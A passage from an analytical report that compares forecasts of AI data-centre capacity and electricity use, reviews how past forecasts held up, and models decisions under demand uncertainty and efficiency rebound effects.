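| Fan and colleagues, on the IEA's Lift-Off Case | over 1,250 TWh | All data centres in the world |
| Fan and colleagues, on Wijnhoven and Paccou | 510 to 880 TWh | AI only |
| Bain | 200 GW | The world's compute requirements |
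| McKinsey | 121 GW | IT load of all US data centres |
| Structure Research | 150 GW | AI-focused data centres |
| Europe 2031, on the AI Futures Project | 435 GW | AI compute |
| Europe 2031 | 370 GW in 2031, so perhaps 300 GW in 2030 | AI compute |
| Epoch AI | 4 to 16 GW | The largest single training run |
| Government Office for Science | none | |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. Structure Research starts from 2.3 GW of AI-focused capacity today, less than a tenth of the Europe 2031 estimate, so the two estimates must cover different buildings. McKinsey counts IT load, and by its figures 84 GW of new IT load needs about 120 GW of total power. At that ratio, its 121 GW for the United States would be about 173 GW of total power. If the IEA's 240 GW is also total power, that would leave less than 70 GW for the rest of the world, including China.

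The gap between the IEA's figure and the AI Futures Project's is too large for different definitions to explain. Adding the IEA's 90 GW of new AI capacity to the 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026 gives about 120 GW, perhaps somewhat more. The AI Futures Project's figure is over three times as high. The IEA expects bottlenecks to hold back construction until 2030, while the AI Futures Project expected suppliers to overcome most of them.

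### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. It distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from deep uncertainty, where they do not know the full range of outcomes. Many scenario planners share this view and also have a practical reason to leave out probabilities. Managers who hear that a future has a 10% chance may stop thinking about it, and the exercise is meant to make them consider it.

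It also makes little sense to assign a probability to a detailed story, because the chance that the world follows every turn of Open Frontier, or of any of the other four, is practically zero. The British scenarios are not mutually exclusive either. The future may combine several of them, so their probabilities would not need to add up to 100%.

In 2001, climate researchers argued over whether scenarios should have probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 emission scenarios without them and called them all equally sound. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely dangerous warming was and would otherwise make up their own odds. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can estimate their probabilities as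 a physicist would. Later events partly supported Schneider. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained, also in *Nature*, that researchers and journalists had for years presented a very high-emission scenario as "business as usual".

Scenarios about compute are also being presented as predictions. The Tom's Hardware headline states that power demand "will double by 2030", although the number comes from a scenario. Organisations that avoid giving probabilities also end up implying them. The IEA wrote that bottlenecks were reducing the likelihood of the more aggressive scenarios before 2030. The Government Office for Science writes that adoption is rapid "in most futures", which sounds like a probability but is a count of scenarios that experts picked for variety.

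The two sides are easier to reconcile if forecasters assign probabilities to ranges of a quantity instead of to whole scenarios. Someone planning a substation may need the probability that demand on their part of the grid will exceed 2 GW, but doesn't need the probability of the Take-Off scenario. A panel can forecast whether demand will pass 2 GW, and the answer can be checked. Scenarios help the panel think of ways demand could reach that level, but whether this improves its forecasts is an empirical question.

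### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance of various events in 1983. One group gave a typical estimate of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave a typical estimate of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended, although a suspension after an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

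Scenarios give reasons why an outcome might happen, and a vivid story makes unusual outcomes feel more possible. This bias is a serious problem for scenarios, but Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, argued in 1993 that it could be useful. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so one bias might correct the other. In his experiments, people did tend to widen their ranges after considering scenarios, if they found the scenarios believable.

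Philip Tetlock tested the use of scenarios on specialists in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts on Canada, for example, to imagine in detail how the country might hold together or break up, and to judge the chances. Afterward, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%, because imagining each future made it seem more plausible and the experts did not lower the probabilities of the others to match. Tetlock found the effect mostly among the open-minded experts he called foxes, who normally forecast better than the "hedgehogs" committed to one big idea. The foxes' forecasts got worse because they gave too much weight to changes that did not happen. The hedgehogs, who most needed to widen their views, mostly dismissed the scenarios.

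Schoemaker and Tetlock may both be right, because they measured different things. Schoemaker studied ranges, which improve when they widen if they were too narrow, while Tetlock studied sets of probabilities, which are wrong if they add up to 150%. Tetlock's questions also favoured people who expected little to change. For example, Canada stayed together. In the 2022 tournament, most participants gave rapid AI progress too little weight, so a vivid story about AI might have helped them.

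Later tests of scenarios had mixed results. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) found that people became more confident in their predictions after reading scenarios, although those who read conflicting ones also gave wider ranges. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal (2019) found that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could make people's demand forecasts and production decisions worse. This is a concern for compute planners, who use high and low cases in a similar way. The most relevant study for infrastructure planners is by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), who ran field experiments with professionals judging long-term investments. Scenarios did not reliably make the professionals less confident, but after working through several, they tended to prefer more flexible options.

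This evidence is a reason to collect the probabilities before anyone reads the stories, and to check afterwards that they still add up to 100%. It also suggests that scenarios improve plans more than they improve forecasts.

### How much to build when demand is uncertain

Suppose a region has to decide how much data-centre capacity to have ready in 2030, and demand could be 5, 10 or 20 GW. Building too much leaves capacity idle. *The gigawatt bubble* (2026), from PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, estimates that each idle gigawatt puts up to $12 billion of data-centre investment and $2 billion of power infrastructure at risk. Building too little means turning customers away, and there is no comparable published figure for that loss. The first table assumes that a missing gigawatt also costs $14 billion.

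The entries are regrets, in billions of dollars. A plan's regret is how much worse off the region is than if it had known demand in advance. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that someone who has no probabilities for the scenarios could choose the plan whose worst regret is smallest.

| Plan | Demand is 5 GW | Demand is 10 GW | Demand is 20 GW | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
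| Build 5 GW | 0 | 70 | 210 | 210 |
| Build 10 GW | 70 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Build 20 GW | 210 | 140 | 0 | 210 |
| Build 10 GW, with power for 20 GW | 90 | 20 | 80 | 90 |

Of the three simple plans, the 10 GW plan has the smallest worst-case regret. The last row is a flexible plan, in which the region prepares power for 20 GW but puts up buildings for only 10 GW. Power is cheaper than buildings but takes longer. The IEA notes that developers can get a data centre running in two to three years, while the electricity system needs more time. If demand takes off, the region builds more and is assumed to finish 5 of the extra 10 GW by 2030. If demand is only 5 GW, the region loses $60 billion on 5 GW of idle buildings and $30 billion on 15 GW of unused power. That total of $90 billion is the flexible plan's worst case, compared with $140 billion for the 10 GW plan.

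The next table shows each plan's worst regret, again in billions of dollars, for other costs of a missing gigawatt.

| Cost of a missing GW | Build 5 GW | Build 10 GW | Build 20 GW | Build 10 GW, with power for 20 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | 105 | **70** | 210 | 90 |
| $14 billion | 210 | 140 | 210 | **90** |
| $28 billion | 420 | 280 | 210 | **150** |
| $42 billion | 630 | 420 | **210** | 220 |

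The flexible plan is best whenever a missing gigawatt costs between about $9 billion and $40 billion. GPU rents give a rough idea of whether it does. Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so a gigawatt runs about 560,000 B200s. They would earn about $23 billion a year if rented out 70% of the time at SemiAnalysis' early December price of $6.62 an hour per GPU. The IEA expects $4 trillion of investment by 2030 for its additional 120 GW, including chips and energy equipment, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is nearly $7 billion a year. A missing gigawatt therefore costs the region about $16 billion a year, before subtracting electricity and staff costs. Rents would fall if everyone built more, so this estimate is probably high, but it is well inside the range.

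The cost of idle capacity is just as debatable. Strategy&'s figure of $12 billion per gigawatt probably leaves out the chips, which make up most of the $33 billion. Planners can order chips later than buildings, so they need not risk that money at the start. McKinsey thinks other customers would use any spare power plants and lines, because American utilities expect to retire 50 to 75 GW of coal and other ageing plants by 2030. It considers building too little the greater near-term risk for the power sector. If power equipment keeps its value, preparing 20 GW of power costs even less than the table assumes, and the flexible plan looks better. Strategy& estimates that 50 to 60 GW could stand idle by 2030, but it compares its medium demand scenario with its high supply scenario, so this is a possible outcome rather than a central forecast. Both consultancies advise the companies that make these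 decisions.

Savage's rule ignores how likely each demand level is, but its result depends on which levels the planner includes. Adding a demand level of 40 GW to the first table makes 20 GW the best plan, with a worst regret of $280 billion, even if there is only one chance in a thousand that demand gets that high. A planner who leaves out 40 GW has in effect judged it too unlikely to matter, so the rule doesn't avoid the argument about probabilities.

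A rough probability is often enough to make the decision. If each idle gigawatt puts $14 billion at risk and each missing gigawatt loses $16 billion, going from 10 to 20 GW pays off on average when the chance of 20 GW of demand is above 14/(14 + 16), or about 47%. If the shortage lasted two years and cost $32 billion per gigawatt, the threshold would be about 30%. The planner does not need to know whether demand will be 11 GW or 17 GW, or whether the chance of high demand is 5% or 20%, because the decision is the same in either case. More forecasting is worth paying for only when the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

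The flexible plan also sets a date for checking the signposts, because buildings for 2030 need a decision by about the end of 2027. By then the planner can see how much of the planned 50 GW at the IEA's 93 AI sites is running, and whether the shortage of memory chips has eased. In the IEA's Headwinds Case, data centres' electricity consumption levels off at around 700 TWh. It was 485 TWh in 2025, and if it keeps growing at that year's rate of 17%, it will pass 700 TWh during 2028. A clear slowdown in the 2026 and 2027 figures would be a reason to leave the second 10 GW unbuilt.

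## How well have past forecasts of data-centre growth held up?

Forecasters have predicted data-centre growth since the late 1990s, mostly in terms of electricity use, because nobody kept comparable records of computing capacity. The early forecasts were far too high, but one from 2016 was too low, and some from 2024 apparently were too.

Most of these forecasts combine an estimate of how much electricity data centres use now with a yearly growth rate. Either can be wrong, and the two errors multiply:

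forecast ÷ outcome = (estimated starting value ÷ true starting value) × ((1 + forecast growth) ÷ (1 + actual growth))ⁿ

Here n is the number of years ahead. A result of 2 means the forecast was double the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half. An error in the starting value changes the result by the same factor however far ahead the forecast goes, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

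### 1999: half of the electricity grid

*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints a May 1999 *Forbes* article in which Mark Mills and Peter Huber argued that the internet would require much more coal. They estimated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. At that rate, a three-gigabyte film would take 1,500 pounds. In the same document, RMI, the energy institute that Lovins co-founded, reports their claim that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and would use 50% in 2008, an increase in its share of about 20% a year. RMI also notes that Mills and Huber had prepared the underlying paper for a group with coal-industry funding.

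Mills and Huber started from an estimate of the internet's electricity use that was far too high. The US government laboratory Berkeley Lab (2001) estimated that all office equipment, online or not, used 71 TWh a year, roughly 2% of US electricity. Researchers who replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data cut the estimate of the internet's share by a factor of about eight, to around 1%. Even if that share had then grown as fast as Mills and Huber expected, it would have reached only 6% in 2008.

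NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, compares Mills and Huber's 50% forecast with an estimate that data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. The ratio exaggerates the error, because Mills and Huber also counted personal computers and the manufacture of computers. Even if everything else they counted had used four times as much electricity as data centres, the total would have been 10%, a fifth of the forecast. IEEE Spectrum's *Fueling the Internet* describes a later version of the forecast, which kept the 8% starting value but gave the internet 20 years to reach 30% to 50%.

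### 2007: another doubling

US data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) recounts that Congress was concerned that data centres could take a third of US energy by 2030 on this trend, and asked for a study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) delivered it in 2007, with modelling by Berkeley Lab. The EPA estimated that servers and data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and projected that use would grow 12% a year, to 107 TWh in 2011, if efficiency kept improving at the same pace.

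Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2016) estimated that US data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, after growth of 24% from 2005 to 2010 and 4% from 2010 to 2014. Those figures imply about 68 TWh in 2011, and the EPA's projection was about 1.6 times that. The EPA's starting value was only 8% above the later estimate. Most of the error came from projecting growth of about 12% a year, when the later figures imply about 4%.

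The 2008 recession slowed companies' purchases of servers, and computing moved into large cloud data centres. Koomey explains in *Surprise!* that nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to these data centres, which needed fewer servers because they kept them busier.

The EPA had also modelled what would happen if companies saved electricity. It projected that use in 2011 would be lower, at about 84 TWh with better day-to-day operation and about 47 TWh if companies generally adopted the best existing practices. Actual use fell between the two. The agency wanted companies to become more efficient, and some did, so its warning may have caused part of the apparent error.

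### 2015: electricity that follows data traffic

In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, who worked for the telecoms company Huawei, published three scenarios for the electricity use of the world's data centres. Use in 2030 was 1,137 TWh in the best case, 2,967 TWh in the expected case and 7,933 TWh in the worst. All three started from about 200 TWh in 2010, so the growth rates were 9%, 14% and 20% a year.

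Andrae and Edler derived electricity use from data traffic, but the two proved only weakly linked. EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (2024) cites IEA figures showing that between 2015 and 2022 the world's data traffic rose by 600% and the work done in data centres by 340%, while data centres' electricity use rose by only 20% to 70%. Electricity use per unit of traffic fell by about 18% to 22% a year. A forecaster who expected traffic to soar but efficiency to improve more slowly would have greatly overestimated consumption. In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the world's data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010.

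Andrae and Edler's scenarios are for 2030, so they cannot be fully judged yet. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Consumption would have to grow by 44% a year to reach the expected case by 2030. The best case would require growth of 19% a year, close to the 17% growth in 2025. If consumption reaches 1,000 TWh in 2030, as in the IEA's main scenario, the best case will be only 14% too high, but because of AI servers, which Andrae and Edler did not consider.

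### 2016: a plateau that ended

By 2016, data-centre electricity use had been nearly flat for years. Berkeley Lab (2016) forecast that it would grow 0.7% a year, to 73 TWh in 2020. The lab expected the number of servers to rise 40% over the decade, but efficiency gains to offset almost all of the added electricity use.

*2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the same laboratory's next full study, found that consumption began rising again in 2017, when AI servers with GPUs became a noticeable part of the stock. It estimates that data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Consumption in 2020 was probably between 87 TWh, if it kept growing at the 2014 to 2018 rate of 7% a year, and 106 TWh, if growth had already risen to the 18% a year averaged from 2018 to 2023. The 2016 forecast was therefore about 5% too low for 2018 and 16%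 to 31% too low for 2020. Extending it to 2023 would have given 75 TWh, less than half of the estimated use.

Even that comparison understates the error in the forecast's growth rate, because the starting value was too high. Shehabi and colleagues now put consumption in 2014 at about 60 TWh instead of 70. From that starting value, the same growth rate would have given about 63 TWh for 2020, which is 28% to 41% too low.

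One laboratory overestimated growth in its 2007 forecast and underestimated it in its 2016 forecast, using broadly the same kind of model. Both times, the forecasters extended the trend of the previous few years.

### EPRI doubles its scenarios

EPRI published its first scenarios for AI-era data centres in *Powering Intelligence* (2024). The scenarios started from electricity use of 152 TWh in 2023 and applied four growth rates, three of them based at least partly on expert assessments that EPRI had commissioned.

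| Scenario, May 2024 | Growth a year | US data centres in 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | 196 TWh | Financial projection from before ChatGPT |
| Moderate | 5% | 214 TWh | Expert assessment |
| High | 10% | 296 TWh | McKinsey estimate and expert assessment |
| Higher | 15% | 404 TWh | Expert assessment with rapid AI growth and limited efficiency gains |

In October 2024 EPRI raised the rates to 6%, 12% and 18%. In February 2026 it switched to counting individual projects. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) sets out three new scenarios. The low scenario includes most of the data centres under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and projects that data centres will use 9% of US electricity in 2030. The medium scenario includes all of those under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning,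 and reaches 13%. The high scenario includes all of those under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning, and reaches 17%. The projections range from 380 to 790 terawatt-hours.

EPRI says its new range is about 60% higher than its 2024 estimates, mainly because of a surge in announced projects and construction. That figure is consistent with a comparison against the October 2024 scenarios. Applying their growth rates to 152 TWh gives 229 to 485 TWh, and the new range is 63% to 66% higher. The new figures are almost double those in the May scenarios. The new medium scenario, at 13% of US electricity, is above the top of both old ranges, which was 9.1% in May and 11% in October.

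The May scenarios were already too low for 2024. They imply 158 to 175 TWh, but EPRI now estimates that data centres used 177 to 192 TWh that year. Much of this error probably comes from the starting value. Shehabi and colleagues estimated 176 TWh for 2023, and applying EPRI's four growth rates to that figure gives 183 to 202 TWh for 2024, which overlaps the newer estimate. The forecasters lacked an accurate figure for how much electricity data centres were using at the time, which is easier to estimate than use in 2030.

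The new low scenario may also be less cautious than it looks. In that scenario, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues report in *Powering Intelligence*, computing capacity (measured as IT load at full power) grows from 35–44 GW in 2024 to 56 GW in 2030, an increase of 27–60%, while electricity use doubles. EPRI must therefore be assuming that data centres will run much closer to full power than they do now, as new sites fill with equipment. If they ran at the same share of full power as in 2024, they would use 225–307 TWh in the low scenario, close to the lower part of the October 2024 range.

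In *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026), Thomas Wilson of EPRI said it was very uncertain how many projects developers would complete. He thought a breakthrough in server efficiency was less of a threat to the near-term figures, because manufacturers would have to scale up production of the new servers very quickly to make much difference by 2028.

### Berkeley Lab's two reports agree, partly by luck

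Berkeley Lab counts equipment instead of projects. Its researchers use shipment data to estimate how many servers of each type are running, multiply by the average power each draws, and add cooling and other overheads. In December 2024, Shehabi and colleagues projected that US data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, a growth rate of 13% to 27% a year.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the model in June 2026. Its central estimates are 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030, and its range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity. The new estimate for 2028 is close to the middle of the older report's range. For 2024, the first year for which the older report gave a range instead of a single estimate, the new estimate of 192 TWh is at the low end.

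The forecasts for 2028 agree because large changes in the assumptions cancelled out. Market analysts had cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, because manufacturers were moving to fewer and more powerful chips. Smith and colleagues raised the assumed power of each AI server accordingly, and added the chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. On the advice of industry experts, they also lowered the assumed average use of inference servers from 40% of their maximum computing rate to around 20%, since operators size these servers for the busiest hours. Wrong assumptions that offset each other in 2028 may not do so in 2030.

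One of the least certain inputs is how much power an AI server draws when idle. Measurements suggest 20% of the maximum, but some industry experts thought it could be 50% in practice. When Smith and colleagues raised both idle power and the average use of inference servers to 30%, the 2030 estimate rose from 649 to 782 TWh. The difference is about 70% of what all US data centres used in 2024. It depends on how operators run their servers, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

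Comparisons of old and new forecasts often get dates or percentages wrong. An article by the environmental research group WRI wrongly gives 2030 as the year for the 325 to 580 TWh projection. A reader who compared that projection with the new estimate of 649 TWh would conclude that the old range was too low, although it held up for the correct year.

Forecasts of data centres' share of US electricity are also hard to compare, because they can assume different totals. EPRI's high scenario is 17%, or 790 TWh, while Berkeley Lab's is 15.3%, or 843 TWh. Berkeley Lab divides by a forecast in which all other uses of electricity grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030, and EPRI evidently expects a smaller total. With EPRI's total, 843 TWh would be about 18%.

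The IEA uses a method much like Berkeley Lab's, but in 2025 it projected about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, below the bottom of the newer Berkeley Lab range. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip and server shipments. If both their figure of 649 TWh and the IEA's worldwide figure of 1,000 TWh were right, the United States would account for 65% of the world's data-centre electricity use, a share high enough to suggest that one of the figures is wrong.

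### Does the error grow with the horizon?

The table compares each forecast with the best later estimate. For dates still in the future, that estimate is a newer projection, which may itself be wrong.

| Forecast | Place and year | Implied growth a year | Forecast | Later figure | Forecast ÷ later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and Huber, 1999 | US, 2008 | 20% (in share) | 50% of electricity | 2% to 10% | 5 to 25 |
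| EPA, 2007 | US, 2011 | 12% | 107 TWh | 68 TWh | 1.6 |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015, expected case | World, 2030 | 14% | 2,967 TWh | 1,000 TWh (projection) | 3.0 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | US, 2020 | 0.7% | 73 TWh | 87 to 106 TWh | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| EPRI, May 2024 | US, 2024 | 3.7% to 15% | 158 to 175 TWh | 177 to 192 TWh | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| EPRI, May 2024 | US, 2030 | 3.7% to 15% | 196 to 404 TWh | 380 to 790 TWh (projection) | 0.5 at each end |
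| Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 | US, 2028 | 13% to 27% | 325 to 580 TWh | 464 TWh (projection) | 0.7 to 1.25 |

Within a single forecast, the error grows with time. The 2016 forecast was 5% too low for 2018, up to 31% too low for 2020 and, if extended, 58% too low for 2023. The pattern is much weaker across forecasts, where an error in the starting value can matter more than the length of the horizon. EPRI's May 2024 scenarios missed within a year, while Berkeley Lab's from the same year look sound for 2028.

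The two US forecasts that have reached their target dates and use reasonably comparable units were both wrong about annual growth by several percentage points. The EPA's rate was about eight points too high. Berkeley Lab's 2016 rate was six to ten points too low, at 0.7% when actual growth from 2014 to 2020 was between 7% and 11%. Smith and colleagues' central estimate implies growth of about 22.5% a year from 2024 to 2030. An error of up to eight points in either direction would put 2030 electricity use between about 430 and 950 TWh, a wider range than their own 521 to 843 TWh. Two past errors are too few to attach a probability to the wider range, but they suggest that planners should prepare for outcomes somewhat outside the published range.

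### Which way do forecasters err?

The direction of the errors has changed with circumstances. Mills and Huber overestimated, as did the EPA, when they forecast during rapid growth. Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast, made after a plateau, was too low. EPRI's May 2024 scenarios break the pattern because they were too low even though AI was already growing quickly when EPRI wrote them. They started from a low value and assumed cautious growth rates.

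Today's forecasters are again assuming that rapid growth will continue. Smith and colleagues say that they model current trends and leave out technological breakthroughs, market shifts and limits on grid power. The same kind of assumption failed in 2007 and 2016. Today's forecasters have better information about the near future than the EPA had, because customers order AI chips six months to two years ahead. This makes the 2028 estimate more reliable than the one for 2030, when shipment forecasts depend on orders that nobody has placed yet. At the National Academies workshop, Arman Shehabi of Berkeley Lab said that growth could flatten again, though a change as large as the one after 2008 would take a similarly groundbreaking innovation.

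Recent revisions have nearly all been upward. EPRI and BloombergNEF raised their US forecasts by half or more, and WRI reports that US utilities' combined forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand from all customers rose from 38 GW in 2023 to 128 GW in 2024. A higher forecast for 2030 doesn't confirm that the earlier one was too low. The agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it appears, because many of them respond to the same project announcements and so tend to revise together. Developers' duplicate applications for grid connections can also inflate utilities' forecasts.

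Electricity companies have lost money before by assuming that a boom would continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* describes how forecasters in the US Pacific Northwest, where demand had grown by 7% a year for two decades, expected serious shortages by the 1980s. A public utility group began building five nuclear plants. The energy shocks of the 1970s then ended this growth trend, the group finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion of its bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors. Planners have also underestimated demand. During a heat wave in August 2020, Californian demand exceeded planners' targets, and nearly half a million people lost power.

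### How much this record can prove

Only three forecasts in the table, those by Mills and Huber, the EPA and Berkeley Lab (2016), have fully reached their target year. All three concern the United States, and Mills and Huber counted much more than data centres. The sample is also biased, because people remember the worst forecasts. NASEO's slides use the *Forbes* prediction as an example of poor forecasting, and a projection that was 10% out would be less likely to appear there.

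Forecasts can only be checked against estimates of electricity use, because the United States has no complete inventory of data centres and their consumption. Many utilities only recently began recording data centres as a separate type of customer. Berkeley Lab put 2014 use at 70 TWh in its 2016 report and at about 60 TWh in its 2024 report. On the lower figure, the EPA's projection for 2011 was about 1.8 times estimated use instead of 1.6 times. EPRI's estimates also include cryptocurrency mining, while Berkeley Lab's don't. A forecast error of 10% or 15% is therefore within the uncertainty of the measurement.

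Ranges without probabilities are the hardest to judge. EPRI wrote in October 2024 that readers should not interpret its scenarios as forecasts, and neither EPRI nor Berkeley Lab states how likely the outcome is to fall inside its range. One standard score for a range adds its width to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the size of the miss multiplied by 2/α, where α is the forecaster's stated chance that the outcome will fall outside the range, so a miss cannot be scored without that probability.

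If US data centres use 570 TWh in 2030, roughly EPRI's new medium scenario, they will exceed the top of EPRI's May 2024 range of 196 to 404 TWh by 166 TWh. That range is 208 TWh wide, so its score (lower is better) would be 208 + 4 × 166 = 872 if EPRI had been 50% sure of it, and 208 + 10 × 166 = 1,868 if EPRI had been 80% sure. A nearly useless range of 0 to 1,000 TWh would score 1,000. EPRI gave no probability for its range, so its scenarios could be rated either better or much worse than the nearly useless one.

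## Do efficiency gains reduce the capacity needed?

The EPA's 2007 forecast was too high partly because computing became more efficient than the agency expected. Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast was too low because efficiency gains stopped offsetting the growth in use. Forecasters of AI compute face the same uncertainty on a larger scale, because the price of getting a given result from AI is falling more than tenfold a year. If people used AI for a fixed list of tasks, that fall would soon make most planned data centres unnecessary.

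Efficiency gains make something cheaper to use, so people use more of it. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption by making steam power worth using in many more places. When the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

### Three kinds of efficiency gain

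Chips can do more calculations per watt, models can need fewer calculations for the same result, and operators can get more work out of the chips they already own. The power that AI equipment draws depends on all three:

IT load = (tasks per second × operations per task) ÷ (operations per joule × share of rated speed achieved)

If the number of tasks grows tenfold in a year while operations per task fall to a third and operations per joule (one watt for one second) rise 1.4-fold, IT load still grows about 2.4-fold.

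Computation per watt improves fairly steadily. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the best AI chips had doubled their energy efficiency every two years, and the group's *AI energy use* still gives an improvement rate of about 40% a year.

The newest chips have improved more at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic. An agent works through many steps and has to keep track of the earlier ones, so the chip fetches a long history from memory for every new word it produces. Faster memory therefore helps agents more than faster arithmetic does. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold by mid-2025. Their estimated combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their combined raw speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

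Extending that jump to 2030 would be a mistake. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but the next platform, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times that of the GB300. When Epoch AI checked its model on a real AI system, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The GB300 also draws about twice as much power as the H200, so the predicted gain per watt is about fourfold.

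Chip makers' own comparisons can be more flattering. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measured how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt. In *NVIDIA Blackwell Leads First Agentic AI Benchmark from Artificial Analysis*, Koparkar says that, by Nvidia's reading of the results, Blackwell serves up to 20 times more agents than Hopper. Nvidia tuned the software for its Blackwell systems, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that this older Hopper chip might have more room for improvement. The power figure also leaves out cooling, networks and ordinary processors.

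Models need fewer calculations when developers train a small model to imitate a large one, store numbers less precisely, or use only part of the model for each word. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency about threefold a year. It bases this on falling prices for open models, which many companies compete to serve, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

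There is no reliable figure for how much the use of installed chips improves each year, but there are estimates of how much room for improvement remains. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a theoretical model of Nvidia's chips with 111 real test runs. The chips achieved about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Perfect software could therefore raise output at most about 1.5-fold where calculating speed is the limit, and 3.3-fold where memory speed is.

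Speculative decoding closes part of this gap. A small model predicts the next several words, and the large model checks them all in one pass instead of producing them one at a time. The chip then reads the large model from memory less often, which raises total output to between 1.6 and 2 times its previous level. An operator gets this gain only once, and most large providers probably have it already.

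| Gain | Recent rate | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per watt | 1.4-fold a year | Power per operation |
| Less computation for the same result | about 3-fold a year | Operations per task |
| Better use of installed chips | one-off gains, such as 1.6-fold to 2-fold from speculative decoding | Chips per task |

The yearly rates multiply to about 4, so electricity per task falls to roughly a quarter each year if the quality of the result stays the same.

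### What fell 13-fold

Prices have fallen faster than that. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

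The cost of a given level of performance fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games. The decline slows over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

These figures apply to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. Most customers don't, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes in its account of the full study, and developers may train models to do well on the tests. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, asked how much of the fall in price comes from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. Selling at a loss lowers the price of a task but not the number of chips it needs.

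### A simple model of the rebound

Compute use equals the number of tasks multiplied by the computation per task. Suppose that the number of tasks responds to price with a constant elasticity ε:

tasks = A × price^(−ε)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand. An elasticity of 0.8 means that a 1% price cut raises the number of tasks by about 0.8%. If price and computation per task both fall by a factor F while A stays the same, then

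new compute use ÷ old compute use = F^ε ÷ F = F^(ε − 1)

With a yearly 13-fold fall and an elasticity of 1.2, compute use is multiplied by 13^0.2, or about 1.7, each year. With an elasticity of 0.8, it is multiplied by 13^(−0.2), or about 0.6. After four years, compute use would be 7.8 times its starting level with the higher elasticity and 0.13 times with the lower, a 60-fold difference. If chips don't improve, a planner who starts with 30 GW would need 233 GW in the first case and 4 GW in the second.

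In this model, efficiency gains raise the need for capacity if the elasticity is above 1 and lower it if the elasticity is below 1. But the model is crude, and its most important simplification is that price and computation fall by the same factor. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and the computation it needs falls only threefold, compute use is multiplied by 13^ε ÷ 3, where ε is the elasticity.

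| Elasticity | Compute use after a year if computation per task falls 13-fold | Compute use after a year if it falls 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
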